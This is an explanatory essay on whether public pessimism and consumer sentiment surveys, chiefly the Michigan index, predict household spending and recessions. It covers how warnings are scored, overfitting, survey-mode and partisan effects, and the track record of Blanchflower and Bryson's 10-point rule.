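# How Well Public Mood About Decline Predicts What Happens

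## Public mood, decline and what counts as a prediction

People in many countries believe that their economy, society or way of life is in decline, and newspapers, economists and scholars often agree. Such beliefs can be sincere and widespread but still be a poor guide to the future. In May 2026 the University of Michigan's Consumer Sentiment Index, a monthly measure of how American households feel about their finances and the economy, fell to 44.8, which Reuters reported as an all-time low. Yet the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1% in the first quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), and 2.2% and 4.3% in the next two, according to its *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

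That contrast does not show that the households were mistaken. The University of Michigan's *Consumer confidence falls as gas prices, inflation worries climb* (2026) reported that 57% of respondents to the May survey brought up high prices, unprompted, as a drain on their finances. An economy can produce more while many of the people in it struggle with high prices. A recession might also come later. Nobody can call the gloom a failed forecast without first establishing what the respondents were gloomy about, what should have followed, and by when.

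### How researchers measure the mood

Consumer sentiment is an index built from survey answers about personal finances, business conditions and whether it is a good time to buy. The economist George Katona founded the Michigan survey in 1946. About 1,000 people now answer it each month, and the University of Michigan's *Survey Description* lists 19 other countries and territories with surveys on the same pattern. Five questions, which Barnes and Olivei (2013), in *The Michigan Surveys of Consumers and Consumer Spending*, reproduce in full, count equally towards the index:

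1. Is your household better or worse off financially than a year ago?
2. Will it be better or worse off a year from now?
3. Will the country as a whole have good or bad times financially over the next twelve months?
4. Are the next five years more likely to bring continuous good times, or spells of widespread unemployment or depression?
5. Is this a good or a bad time to buy large household items, such as furniture or a refrigerator?

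The University of Michigan's *Index Calculations* gives the arithmetic. For each question, take the percentage of favourable answers, subtract the percentage of unfavourable ones and add 100. Call the five results x₁ to x₅. Then

index = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅) ÷ 6.7558 + 2

where 6.7558 ties the scale to its level in 1966 and the 2 corrects for an old change in the sample. If good and bad answers balance on every question, the index stands at about 76. On this formula, a reading of 44.8 means that bad answers outnumbered good ones by about 42 percentage points on the average question. The index therefore counts how many people are gloomy, and not how gloomy they are: a family that expects to lose its home weighs the same as one that expects to be slightly short at the end of the month. The university also publishes two partial indexes. Questions 2, 3 and 4 make up the Expectations Index,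 and questions 1 and 5 the Current Conditions Index.

A second American measure comes from the Conference Board, a business research group. Two of the five questions PollingReport lists for it are about employment, so the two indexes can diverge when jobs are plentiful and prices are high.

Societal pessimism is the expectation that life in one's country will get worse, whatever one expects for oneself. Steenvoorden and van der Meer (2017), in *Continent of pessimism or continent of realism*, define it slightly more broadly as citizens' concern that their society is in decline. They measure it with a question from the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, about whether things in the respondent's country are going in the right or wrong direction. In 2012, 53% of EU citizens were pessimists. Statistics Netherlands uses a similar question and also asks people to accept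 or reject two statements: that the future looks hopeful, and that life is getting worse for most people (*How questions on pessimism were formulated*).

None of these questions specifies what is going wrong. Steenvoorden and van der Meer prefer this because they want to measure a general sense of deterioration, but the vagueness makes the answers hard to match to any one outcome. They cite a poll from the 2016 American presidential campaign in which 69% of Donald Trump's voters and 8% of Hillary Clinton's thought the country was going in the wrong direction, although both groups lived in the same economy.

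Declinism is the belief that a country or society is in lasting decline. In a survey of 31 countries by the polling company Ipsos (2025), 57% of people said their country was in decline and 56% said its society was broken. These answers do not distinguish a temporary setback from a lasting decline, and the mood behind them can improve quickly. The share of Mexicans who said their society was broken fell by 29 percentage points between 2016 and 2025, a period of major political change there.

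Elite pessimism means gloomy forecasts by economists, scholars, officials or business leaders rather than the general public. Economists often put their forecasts in numbers, which makes them easy to collect. For example, Reuters' *US consumer sentiment improves further in early December* (2026) reports that economists polled before the Michigan release of December 2026 expected an index of 53.0, and the actual figure was 55.7. Scholars more often write books and essays, so somebody has to interpret what they forecast. In *The U.S.: Decline or Renewal?*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1988) counted five waves of American declinism since the 1950s, the fifth at its height as he wrote, but another reader of the same works might count four or six.

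### Four distinctions

People tend to think better of their own lives than of their country. In an Ipsos poll of 30 countries in late 2025, whose results Voronoi published, 50% said the year had been bad for them and their family, and 66% said it had been bad for their country. This gap does not prove either answer wrong. The answers would be hard to reconcile if they described only living standards, since a country's living standards are those of its people, but the national question also covers politics, crime and much else that most respondents know from the news. Because the answers differ, a forecaster has to choose between the personal and national outlooks or combine them, as the Michigan index does. In December 2026 that index rose because respondents had become more hopeful about the economy, even though their view of their current personal finances slipped.

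It is just as easy to confuse how good people think society is with whether they think it is getting better or worse. Dutch surveys have asked about both, and van Houwelingen (2016) compared the answers in *Societal pessimism in Japan, the United States, and The Netherlands*. In each year from 2008 to 2010, the Dutch gave their society an average grade of 6.2 out of 10, while between 43% and 45% said it had got worse over the previous twelve months and at most 6% said it had improved. If people had really seen society worsen that often, the average grade should have fallen. Van Houwelingen also had grades from the same people at the start and end of a year. Among those who said afterwards that things had got worse, about as many had raised their grade as had lowered it. He suggests that people may get used to a worsening society, or may grade it against other countries that they think are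 worsening too.

A forecaster can get opposite signals from an index's level and its change. The Michigan index rose from 51.5 in November 2026 to 55.7 in December, which was good news, but the economist Menzie Chinn pointed out in *Preliminary UMich Sentiment Upside Surprise* (2026), on the blog Econbrowser, that it was still low. The 4.2-point rise was also not statistically significant, since the university puts the smallest significant monthly movement at 4.8 points.

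Decline can be absolute, meaning having less than before, or relative, meaning growing more slowly than others. Suppose two countries start with equal incomes, and one grows by 1% a year and the other by 3%. After 25 years the slower country is 28% richer than it was, but its income has fallen to 61% of the other's. Someone who predicted decline and someone who predicted progress could both claim to have been right. A country's relative standing can also improve because others do badly. American power rose in relative terms after the 1980s as the Soviet Union fell and Japan stagnated, according to an essay on the history website Bunk. Economists make a similar distinction when they compare generations. Absolute mobility is the share of people who earn more, after inflation, than their parents did at the same age, regardless of how they rank among their contemporaries.

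Much public gloom seems to be about how a country is changing rather than how it compares with others. In 2013, according to van Houwelingen's figures, 85% of Japanese agreed that Japan was a better country than most others. In another survey a year later, 60% of Japanese adults thought Japan's future fifty years on was dark, and 7% thought it was bright.

For prediction, the most important distinction is between a mood that reflects the present and one that forecasts the future. Steenvoorden and van der Meer followed 23 EU countries through 13 surveys between 2006 and 2012 and found that economic growth and unemployment were the main explanation for changes in pessimism within a country. This suggests that Europeans were reacting sensibly to events, but it doesn't show that they foresaw them. Because bad years tend to come in runs, people who are gloomy in the first will seem to have predicted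 the second, even if they were only reacting to current conditions. The fair test is how much a mood measure improves a forecast that already uses ordinary economic data.

The Michigan headline index can hide a difference between how people judge current conditions and what they expect. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that the headline index barely moved in October 2026, at 48.0, while the Current Conditions Index fell by 8.3% and the Expectations Index rose by 5.4%. Even the answers about the future are not pure forecasts. In Chinn's breakdown by party, Republicans' expectations moved one way after the congressional elections of November 2026 and those of Democrats and independents moved the other, which cannot have made both groups better forecasters of the same economy.

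Public mood may also affect the outcome. The Michigan researchers have long held that when many people turn pessimistic at once, they put off large purchases, which slows the economy. A forecast that helps cause what it predicts is self-fulfilling. A forecast can also be self-defeating if it prompts people to prevent the outcome, and it will then look like a mistake in any simple count of warnings and disasters.

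### Scoring a warning

Such a tally needs four quantities. The hit rate is the share of bad outcomes that a warning preceded. The false alarm rate is the share of periods or cases without a bad outcome that had a warning anyway. The base rate is how often the bad outcome happens, with or without a warning. The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, and it measures how much a warning should change a belief.

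In a hypothetical country with 100 years of records, a recession followed 15 of the years. Mood fell sharply in 12 of those 15 years and in 17 of the other 85.

| | Recession followed | No recession followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood fell sharply | 12 | 17 | 29 |
| Mood did not fall sharply | 3 | 68 | 71 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The hit rate is 12 out of 15, or 80%. The false alarm rate is 17 out of 85, or 20%, and the likelihood ratio is therefore 4. To turn this into the chance of a recession after a warning, one uses Bayes' rule, the theorem for updating a probability on new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

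odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

The odds of a recession before the warning are 15 to 85. Multiplying them by 4 gives 60 to 85, or 12 to 17, which is a 12 in 29 chance, or 41%. This matches the table, where recessions followed 12 of the 29 sharp falls.

In this country, a sharp fall in mood raises the chance of a recession from 15% to 41%, and a year without such a fall lowers it to about 4%. The warning is therefore worth having, even though a recession remains less likely than not after it. Many people would guess 80% instead of 41%, because they take the hit rate for the chance that the warning is right. The chance after a warning also depends heavily on the base rate. With the same likelihood ratio of 4, a warning of something that happens in 5 years out of 100 would raise its chance only to 17%.

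Counting correct calls would be misleading here. The mood rule is right in 80 of the 100 years, counting 12 recessions it predicted and 68 quiet years in which it correctly gave no warning. A forecaster who never predicts a recession is right in 85 years but gives no information about when one will come. A commentator who predicts a recession every year has a hit rate of 100%, but his false alarm rate is also 100%. His likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and his warnings shouldn't change anyone's beliefs. The same is true of a public that always thinks the country is in decline, however many declines it appears to have predicted.

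The likelihood ratios of separate warnings can be multiplied only if the groups giving them err independently of each other. If households and economists each had a likelihood ratio of 4 and both gave warning, multiplying would give 16 and put the chance of recession at 74%. If the two groups read the same news, the second warning adds less, and perhaps nothing.

### Rules fitted to the past, and prophecies without dates

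In the invented example, someone had to decide how steep a fall counts as sharp and how soon a recession must follow. If they made those choices after looking at the 15 recessions, the 80% hit rate partly measures how well they fitted the rule to those recessions.

The danger is greater with fewer events, and real records are short. The United States went through six recessions between 1978 and 2020. A worthless signal that gives a warning at random one-fifth of the time has a less than 2% chance of catching four or more of six recessions. If a researcher tries 100 such signals, all independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 82%. A researcher can quickly get through 100 combinations by varying the survey, the size of the fall and the lead time, and the best one will look impressive in a chart.

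The remedy is an out-of-sample test, which tries the rule on events that weren't used to construct it, such as those in later years or another country. Rules often do worse on such events. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *Reassessing the Relationship Between Consumer Sentiment and Spending* (2026) gives an example. Before 2020, the correlation between the Michigan index and annual growth in consumer spending, measured over ten-year periods, averaged 0.69, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The latest ten-year figure is close to zero. Someone who fitted a rule to the earlier decades would have had good reason to trust it, but it would have predicted recent spending growth poorly.

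A fair test also has to specify in advance which figure will count as the outcome. The Bureau of Economic Analysis put American growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.5%, and later at 2.2%, so a forecast of "less than 2%" was right by the earlier figure and wrong by the later one.

Many prophecies of decline are too vague to test. According to the essay on Bunk, Huntington liked to quote an old line to the effect that if Rome and Carthage fell, no country is immortal. This may well be true of the United States, but the line gives no date, so another three centuries of American power would not count against it. A prophecy that doesn't specify a measure of decline is also untestable, because its author can always find something that got worse. If a prophecy can't miss, we can't calculate a hit rate or false alarm rate, so we can't know how seriously to take the warning.

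Survey answers fall somewhere in between. Two of the Michigan questions about the country cover fixed periods, the next twelve months and the next five years, so a researcher can compare the answers with what happened. An answer of "wrong direction" has no time limit, so anyone scoring it must choose a date and a measure, and the score partly reflects those choices. The Chicago economists' own forecasts specify a date and a measure. Using data up to April 2026, they predicted that consumer spending, after inflation, would grow by 1.3% over the twelve months to October 2026 based on the Michigan index, or by 2.0% based on their own index, which corrects for the Michigan index's recent biases.

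## Consumer sentiment as a forecast of household spending

Household spending should be one of the easier things for consumer sentiment to predict, because several of the Michigan questions bear directly on it and the answers come out before the official figures. When Reuters reported the first December reading on 4 December 2026, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) had published spending figures only up to October. November's were due on 23 December, according to BEA's *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026). But an early reading helps a forecaster only if it contains information that older data do not.

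### The standard test

Economists check this by making the same forecast with and without sentiment. José Mustre-del-Río and Jalen Nichols of the Kansas City Fed, one of the regional banks of the American central bank, ran a typical version in *Forecasting with Feelings* (2025). Their baseline forecast has this form:

g(t+1) = a + b₀g(t) + … + b₃g(t−3) + c₀y(t) + … + c₃y(t−3)

Here g(t) is the growth of consumer spending in quarter t, and y(t) is the growth of labour income, both adjusted for inflation. Labour income means wages, salaries and government benefits, less social insurance contributions. The forecast for the next quarter uses the latest four readings of each. Linear regression finds the values of a, b and c that would have forecast past spending growth most closely. The second forecast adds terms for current and past sentiment, d₀s(t) + d₁s(t−1) + …, and re-estimates all the values.

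If sentiment adds predictive power, the second forecast should have smaller errors out of sample. The test uses new data because an extra variable can never worsen the fit to the data used to estimate the model, and even a column of random numbers would usually improve it slightly. A common measure is the mean absolute error, the average size of the errors regardless of direction.

A mood index can be closely correlated with spending and still fail this test. The Chicago Fed puts the average pre-2020 correlation at 0.69 for the Michigan index and 0.60 for the Conference Board's. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, about 48% and 36%. That is a lot for a handful of survey questions, but people's answers respond to the same pay and prices that drive the baseline forecast.

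Suppose that the baseline forecast has a correlation of 0.85 with spending growth and 0.75 with sentiment. Both numbers are invented. The share of the variation that the baseline and the Michigan index explain together is then

(0.85² + 0.69² − 2 × 0.85 × 0.69 × 0.75) ÷ (1 − 0.75²) = 0.729

The baseline alone explains 0.85², or 72.3%, of the variation. An index that explains almost half of the variation by itself would thus raise that share by less than one percentage point.

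### Little extra information, even before the pandemic

*Does Consumer Sentiment Forecast Household Spending?* (Carroll, Fuhrer and Wilcox, 1994), an influential early test, found that the Michigan index added little to forecasts of consumer spending, according to the Kansas City Fed's summary. But Jason Bram and Sydney Ludvigson (1998) found that the Conference Board's index improved on forecasts based on past spending and labour income. Most of that gain seems to have come from the 1980s, and it had faded by 1996, when their data end.

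Ludvigson returned to the subject in 2004, and the Chicago Fed cites her for the finding that sentiment adds little once a forecast includes other forward-looking measures. These could include share prices and bond yields, which respond almost at once to news that may take weeks to show up in a monthly survey. A forecaster who already watches the markets therefore has less to learn from households.

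Mustre-del-Río and Nichols estimated their models on data from 1967 to 2019 so that the pandemic's swings would not distort them. For the forecast with sentiment, they averaged six versions, which used the Michigan index, the Conference Board index or both, and either the full indexes or only the answers about expectations. Over the past 30 years, the forecasts with and without sentiment have tracked each other closely. Adding sentiment improved the forecast little, even though the estimation data included most of those years, which should favor the version with more variables.

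The Kansas City Fed measures growth against the same quarter a year earlier, which puts sentiment at a disadvantage in one-quarter-ahead forecasts. Three of the four quarterly changes have already happened, so past spending will predict the figure well almost automatically. But the result was the same for forecasts a full year ahead, when none of the changes has happened yet, so this overlap cannot be the whole explanation.

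The test was useful in May 2025, when sentiment had been falling for months and people wondered whether spending would fall too. The two forecasts for the next two quarters differed by no more than half a percentage point, and neither showed a sharp contraction. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said of sentiment and spending that month, "It's not been a strong link at all," but added that he would not completely dismiss the surveys.

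Consumer sentiment and household spending rose and fell together before the pandemic, but forecasters would have predicted spending almost as well without the surveys. The surveys have a better reputation than these results support. Hector Sandoval, an economist at the University of Florida, told Marketplace (2025) that sentiment had "worked perfectly" as a predictor of spending in that period.

### The break after 2020

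The correlation between consumer sentiment and household spending has largely disappeared since 2020. According to the Chicago Fed, the Michigan index's ten-year correlation has dropped to near zero, while the Conference Board's fell below 0.25 in 2020 and has since recovered to about 0.35. Because both fell at around the same time, the Chicago Fed's economists think the onset of the pandemic recession contributed more to the declines than any difference between the two surveys.

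The ten-year figures will include the spring of 2020 until 2030, so a few extraordinary months can depress the correlation for a decade. But the Chicago economists find that the correlation was already falling before 2020 and has stayed weak well after the recession, so the pandemic probably made an existing problem much worse.

The table below gives quarterly averages of the Michigan index since 2022. Averages up to early 2025 come from the University of Michigan's *The Index of Consumer Sentiment*. Later ones come from monthly readings, most of which appear on Equibles' data page *University of Michigan*. The last average includes the preliminary reading for December 2026.

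| Year | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Lowest month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 63.1 | 57.8 | 56.1 | 58.8 | 50.0 (June) |
| 2023 | 64.6 | 62.3 | 69.6 | 64.9 | 59.0 (May) |
| 2024 | 78.4 | 71.5 | 68.1 | 72.1 | 66.4 (July) |
| 2025 | 64.5 | 55.0 | 58.3 | 52.5 | 51.0 (November) |
| 2026 | 55.4 | 48.0 | 51.7 | 51.7 | 44.8 (May) |

The index recovered from 50.0 in June 2022, when inflation peaked, to 79.4 in March 2024. It then lost 10 points in two months, while the survey was moving from telephone to web interviews. It lost nearly 20 more between January and April 2025. Econbrowser's *Did U.Mich Sample Overweighting of Democrats Lead to a Biased Reading* quotes the survey's staff, who connected that drop with escalating tariff announcements. The index fell again, from 56.6 in February 2026 to 44.8 in May, amid the economic fallout of the war with Iran. Dawn's *US consumer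 confidence fell even further than estimated in May* (2026) reported that the May reading was the lowest since the data began in 1952.

Consumer spending didn't follow sentiment. The FRED series *Real Personal Consumption Expenditures (PCEC96)*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows inflation-adjusted spending between 2.4% and 2.8% higher than a year earlier in every month from June to October 2026. Of those five months, July had the slowest spending growth and the highest sentiment. The overall economy also kept growing. The labour market doesn't obviously explain the record gloom either, since the Chicago Fed describes its developments since 2018 as mostly positive, apart from the 2020 recession.

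### Web interviews

The simplest explanation is that the survey moved online between April and June 2024, and people tend to give gloomier answers on a web form than to an interviewer. The university had run an experimental web survey alongside the telephone one since 2017, so the two can be compared directly. *Sentiment, Web-Based Data Collection, and Partisanship* (Hsu, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between the two series. In June 2022 the telephone reading was 50.0 and the web reading was 46.3.

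Joanne Hsu, who directs the survey, concludes that May 2026 was a true low, because 44.8 is below both figures. Other estimates would change that conclusion. Ryan Cummings and Ernie Tedeschi (2024) estimate that the web effect was about 9 points soon after the switch. Adding that to the May reading gives about 54, which is above the telephone figure for June 2022. The Chicago Fed estimates that recent readings are 25 to 30 points too low for all reasons combined, which would put the May figure between about 70 and 75, close to the average for 2024.

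The Chicago estimate comes from comparing the Michigan index with five other measures. One is the Conference Board's index, and the other four are daily: surveys by the polling companies Morning Consult and Rasmussen Reports, an index of the tone of economic news from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, and a social media index from the bank Goldman Sachs. The statistical model treats any lasting departure of the Michigan index from the rest as measurement error. Subtracting this error leaves the Chicago economists' own index, the Composite Consumer Sentiment Index. Morning Consult's survey makes up 93% of the composite, so the composite is nearly a single company's survey converted to Michigan's scale.

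This method can show that the Michigan index has diverged from the others, but not which is right. Michigan's respondents might be reporting a hardship that the other surveys miss. The Chicago economists doubt that web interviewing alone caused the divergence, because nearly all the other measures are collected online too, and Morning Consult asks the same five questions. The Conference Board's survey went online in 2021 with little effect. The economists suspect that web interviewing interacts in some way with the topics the Michigan survey covers.

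Hsu's comparison is more direct because it holds the questions and the date constant, although her web samples before 2024 were small. The switch to the web probably explains a drop of between 4 and 10 points in 2024. It can't explain why the correlation weakened years earlier, and a one-time change of method is a poor explanation for a gap that has kept widening since.

### Party politics

Americans' answers depend heavily on whether their party holds the White House. Hsu's figures for the two lowest points of recent years, both from web interviews, show how completely the parties changed places:

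| | June 2022, Democratic president | May 2026, Republican president |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 62.8 | 32.8 |
| Independents | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Republicans | 31.3 | 84.6 |
| Everyone | 46.3 | 44.8 |

Republicans' sentiment rose 53 points, but their spending probably did not rise to match. Such answers add noise to a forecast, and Sandoval told Marketplace that this "contamination" has become more pronounced since the pandemic. But the noise largely cancels out in the national figure. Independents were almost exactly as gloomy in May 2026 as in June 2022, and Hsu finds that the national index has long followed independents' sentiment closely.

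Some critics suspect instead that the sample contains too few Republicans. From March 2025, their share was below its historical range of 21% to 31%. Based on the May 2026 figures, the index would fall by 2.2 points if 5% of the sample changed from Republican to independent. A 25-point fall would require more than half the sample to change this way, and Republicans never made up that much of it.

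The missing Republicans may also have changed their affiliation. About one in five respondents names a different affiliation when interviewed again six or twelve months later. If Republicans who become unhappy with the economy start calling themselves independents, the remaining Republicans will look more cheerful, and the gap between the parties will exaggerate the effect of party loyalty.

Respondents' county of residence is a more stable measure of the sample's partisan makeup than the party they say they belong to. Between 2015 and early 2024, the share of the telephone sample living in reliably Democratic counties exceeded the share in reliably Republican ones by an average of 22 percentage points. The difference in the population is 8 to 10 points, and the web sample is close to that. The switch to the web therefore brought in more people from Republican areas, who would have tended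 to lower the index under a Democratic president and raise it under a Republican one. If this were the main cause of the gap that the Chicago Fed measures, the gap should have narrowed after January 2025, but it grew.

Sentiment shifted along party lines after the November 2026 elections, and Econbrowser attributes December's jump in overall expectations more to Democrats and independents than to Republicans. In the web interviews, independents lean slightly towards the mood of whichever party is out of power, so they are not entirely neutral judges. Expected inflation over the coming year also fell, from 4.7% in early October to 3.5% in early December, so some of the improvement may reflect relief about prices. The headline figures cannot separate this from the effect of the election.

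### Prices, unequal gains and the news

People who complain about the cost of living often mean the level of prices, whereas economists usually report how fast prices are rising. If prices rise by 8% in one year and by 2% in each of the next three, inflation is low by the end, but the same shopping costs about 15% more than it did at the start. Household spending depends more on current income, so it can keep growing while people still resent the higher prices. Sentiment tied to the price level would then no longer correlate with spending growth.

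Some good evidence suggests that people worry less about losing their jobs than about what their pay will buy. In May 2026, 57% of respondents brought up high prices unprompted, up from 50% in April, according to Dawn. The University of Michigan's *Preliminary Results for October 2026* reported that views on whether it was a good time to buy large items "plummeted amid high prices and borrowing costs". The Chicago Fed cites Brave and Herbstman (2023), who found that since 2020 the Michigan index has responded less to unemployment and more to the growth of income after tax and inflation.

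However, the price level can't be the only cause, because the Michigan index was 29 points higher in March 2024 than in June 2022 even though prices had risen. Either people get used to high prices, or they also care about how fast prices are rising. Brave and Herbstman also found a drop in the Michigan index's average level after 2020 that ordinary economic data did not explain. The Conference Board's index has no such drop. Pelzman (2025) found a break at about the same time in how happy Americans say they are, which suggests that part of the gloom may not be about the economy.

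Unequal gains could also separate mood from spending, even if both are measured accurately, because the index reflects how many people answer favourably, regardless of how much they spend. Suppose the best-off fifth of households do 40% of all spending and increase theirs by 6% after inflation, while everyone else cuts back by 0.5%. Total spending then rises by 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 2.1%. If the first group answers all five Michigan questions favourably and everyone else answers them unfavourably, the index stands at about 32, far below its actual record low.

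The 2026 surveys show signs of such a split. Trading Economics reported that February's rise in sentiment came largely from people with substantial shareholdings, while sentiment among those without shares stagnated. The University of Michigan reported that sentiment fell steeply in October among people with lower incomes and those with small portfolios. Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026) reported that dividends were among the main sources of that month's rise in personal income. However, none of these sources measures what each group spent. Inequality is also much older than 2020, so it can explain the break only if the gains became more unevenly shared around then.

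Gloomy news coverage is the weakest of these explanations for the recent fall in the Michigan index, though many commentators blame it. From 2024 the index fell well below the level implied by the Chicago Fed's measures of tone in traditional news and social media, while the Conference Board's index stayed closer to them. These measures don't track what any particular household reads or watches, so the news may still matter to some people.

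## Recession warnings from households, newspapers and economists

Consumer sentiment could add little to forecasts of spending growth in ordinary quarters and still be useful just before a recession. Recessions are rare and costly, and governments, firms and families would prepare differently if they had a year's warning. Households, newspapers and professional economists have each left a record long enough to show whether they give that warning.

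### The 10-point rule

The labour economists David Blanchflower and Alex Bryson argue that ordinary people notice a downturn before it appears in official statistics, and call this "the economics of walking about". Workers know at once when their employer has stopped replacing staff, and a survey can combine many such observations within weeks.

In *The Economics of Walking About and Predicting Unemployment in the USA* (2022), Blanchflower and Bryson use the rule that a fall of at least 10 points in an index of consumer expectations warns of a recession 6 to 18 months later. They apply it to the Michigan Expectations Index and to a similar Conference Board index, which is based on questions about business conditions, jobs and family income six months ahead. They report that these indexes predicted all six American recessions since 1978. The recession dates come from a committee of the National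 Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation. The committee usually announces a recession five to twelve months after it begins.

The table below shows the month when each index first fell 10 points below its earlier peak, based on monthly readings around each recession in the paper's appendix.

| Recession began | Conference Board index down 10 points | Notice | Michigan index down 10 points | Notice |
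|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | November 1978 | 14 months | December 1978 | 13 months |
| July 1981 | December 1980 | 7 months | December 1980 | 7 months |
| July 1990 | January 1990 | 6 months | May 1990 | 2 months |
| March 2001 | March 2000 | 12 months | December 2000 | 3 months |
| December 2007 | October 2007 | 2 months | April 2007 | 8 months |
| February 2020 | March 2020 | None | March 2020 | None |

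On this timing, the indexes fell before five of the six recessions. They gave no warning of the 2020 recession, because both were at their peaks in February and fell only in March, after it had begun. Households could hardly have foreseen the pandemic.

The 1981 warning is also doubtful. Expectations dropped sharply in December 1980 but then recovered, and by May 1981 the Michigan index was only about 3 points below its peak. Anyone who checked it then, two months before the recession, would have concluded that the danger had passed. In 1990, 2001 and 2007, only one of the two indexes gave at least six months' notice, and it was not the same one each time, so a forecaster who had chosen one index in advance would have missed at least one of those warnings.

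The bigger problem is that Blanchflower and Bryson list the falls that came before recessions but don't count the 10-point falls that no recession followed. They also devised the rule already knowing about all six recessions, so its record is not an out-of-sample test.

### The warning of October 2021

The first real test came almost at once. The Conference Board's expectations index fell from 111.9 in March 2021 to 86.6 in September, and the Michigan index fell from 83.5 in June to 68.1 in September. On VoxEU, a website where economists discuss policy, Blanchflower and Bryson pointed out that the falls were as large as those of 2007. In the accompanying working paper, *The Economics of Walking About and Predicting US Downturns* (2021), they wrote that the United States was "entering recession now (Autumn 2021)".

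They knew that some evidence pointed the other way. Unemployment was falling, whereas in 2007 the job market had been weakening along with expectations. They thought that government support for jobs had made the employment figures an unreliable guide, and that fear of COVID-19 might hold the economy back. Unlike most predictions of decline, their forecast gave a date. They called it "a bold call" and admitted that the data might be giving "a false steer".

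They later gave a number as well. Their 2022 paper includes an equation that forecasts the unemployment rate a year ahead:

unemployment in 12 months = 7.04 + 0.476 × unemployment now − 0.0127 × Conference Board expectations − 0.0337 × Michigan expectations

In February 2022, unemployment was 3.8% and the two indexes stood at 80.8 and 59.4. The equation gives a rate of 5.8% for February 2023 (7.04 + 1.81 − 1.03 − 2.00). A rise of two percentage points in a year would have meant a recession much like other recent ones. The actual rate in February 2023 was 3.6%.

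Falling expectations explain only part of the error. They added 1.2 points to the forecast, but it would still have been 4.6% if both indexes had stayed at their 2021 peaks, because in the equation unusually low unemployment tends to rise again. The equation does better on earlier recessions, giving 5.4% for February 2002, when unemployment was 5.7%, and 6.2% for November 2008, when it was 6.8%. But Blanchflower and Bryson estimated it on data that included those years, so only the 2023 forecast was out of sample.

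The best defence of the 2021 call is that American GDP fell in the first quarter of 2022 and, on the estimates available that year, in the second quarter too. Many countries would call that a recession. However, later revisions turned the second quarter's fall into a small gain, and the NBER's committee did not declare a recession in 2022. It did not count two quarters of falling GDP in 1947 as a recession either. The dip in GDP also does not support the unemployment forecast, which was wrong in both direction and size.

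Consumer sentiment kept falling until June 2022. Even if that low counts as a new warning, no recession followed within its 18-month window, which ended in December 2023.

### The falls of 2025 and 2026

Sentiment had recovered by early 2024, so the 2025 collapse was a separate warning. The headline Michigan index fell nearly 20 points in the three months to April 2025. In November the Expectations Index was 51.0, down from 76.9 a year earlier (University of Michigan, 2025).

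People were especially worried about jobs. In the November survey, 69% expected unemployment to rise over the next year, up from 32% twelve months before. The share had also reached 69% in November 2008, during the financial crisis, although web interviews may have raised the recent figure. In *The Sahm Rule and Predicting the Great Recession Across OECD Countries* (2022), Blanchflower and Bryson also apply their rule to this question, treating a rise of 10 points above the lowest reading of the previous twelve months as a warning. The increase in 2025 was more than three times that.

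Unemployment then fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026 (Carbonaro, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*, 2026), so the majority had been wrong about the direction. People who had turned gloomy earlier in 2025 had a better case. The labour economist Guy Berger notes in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026) that the November 2026 rate was the lowest since January 2025, which means that unemployment had risen in between. Households seem to have noticed a weaker job market, but they expected it to get much worse than it did.

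The NBER's committee has not dated a recession in the eighteen months from April 2025 to October 2026. The last one it dated began in February 2020. The committee announces recessions late, so this result is slightly provisional for 2025. But the economy was growing quickly in the third quarter of 2026, and Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators* (2026) found that all the main measures of employment were rising by November.

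It is too early to judge whether the headline index's fall in 2026 predicted a recession. The index fell 11.8 points between February and May, so a recession that began by November 2027 would count as a hit. In a worrying sign, employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 92,000. Menzie Chinn, in Econbrowser's *The Employment Release and Business Cycle Indicators* (2026), points out that revisions to such figures averaged 53,000 in 2025, so the loss could easily become a gain. But he also sees a slowdown in private hiring over several months.

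Since its publication, the 10-point rule has produced two false alarms, in 2021–22 and 2025, and one warning that is still open. No recession has occurred in that time, so the rule has had no hits or misses.

These years also allow a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. If each warning lasts 18 months, the warnings of August 2021 and April 2025 covered 36 of the 72 months from January 2021 to December 2026, or 50%. Even with the generous hit rate of five out of six, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.7, so a warning would raise a 15% chance of recession to 23%. The estimate comes from six turbulent years, and calmer decades might give a better one, but a 10-point fall is not strong evidence on its own.

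### Fear of unemployment in Europe

Six American recessions are too few to settle much, and European surveys cover many more countries. In *Labour Market Expectations and Unemployment in Europe* (2023), Blanchflower and Bryson used monthly data from 29 countries between January 1985 and October 2022. The European Commission's survey asks how people expect the number of unemployed in their country to change over the next 12 months. There are five possible answers, from "increase sharply" to "fall sharply". The score for a country is

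fear = % sharp increase + ½ × % slight increase − ½ × % slight fall − % sharp fall

so it runs from −100, if everyone expects a sharp fall, to +100, if everyone expects a sharp increase.

The economists then found that fear predicts unemployment a year later, even after accounting for current unemployment. A 10-point rise in fear is associated with unemployment about 0.3 percentage points higher after 12 months. When they tested each country separately, the relationship was statistically significant in 18 of the 29, including France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom.

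The financial crisis is the best example. The EU's fear score rose from 0.8 in July 2007 to 27 in September 2008 and 69 in March 2009. Unemployment in the EU was still falling in early 2008, so the public had turned pessimistic well before the job market weakened. Officials were slower to do so, and in autumn 2008 the European Commission's forecasts underestimated the coming rise in unemployment in almost every country. That September, a British parliamentary committee asked Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, about unemployment. He replied that "the Almighty has not vouchsafed to me the path of unemployment data". The British rate rose from 5.5% to 7.9% over the next year.
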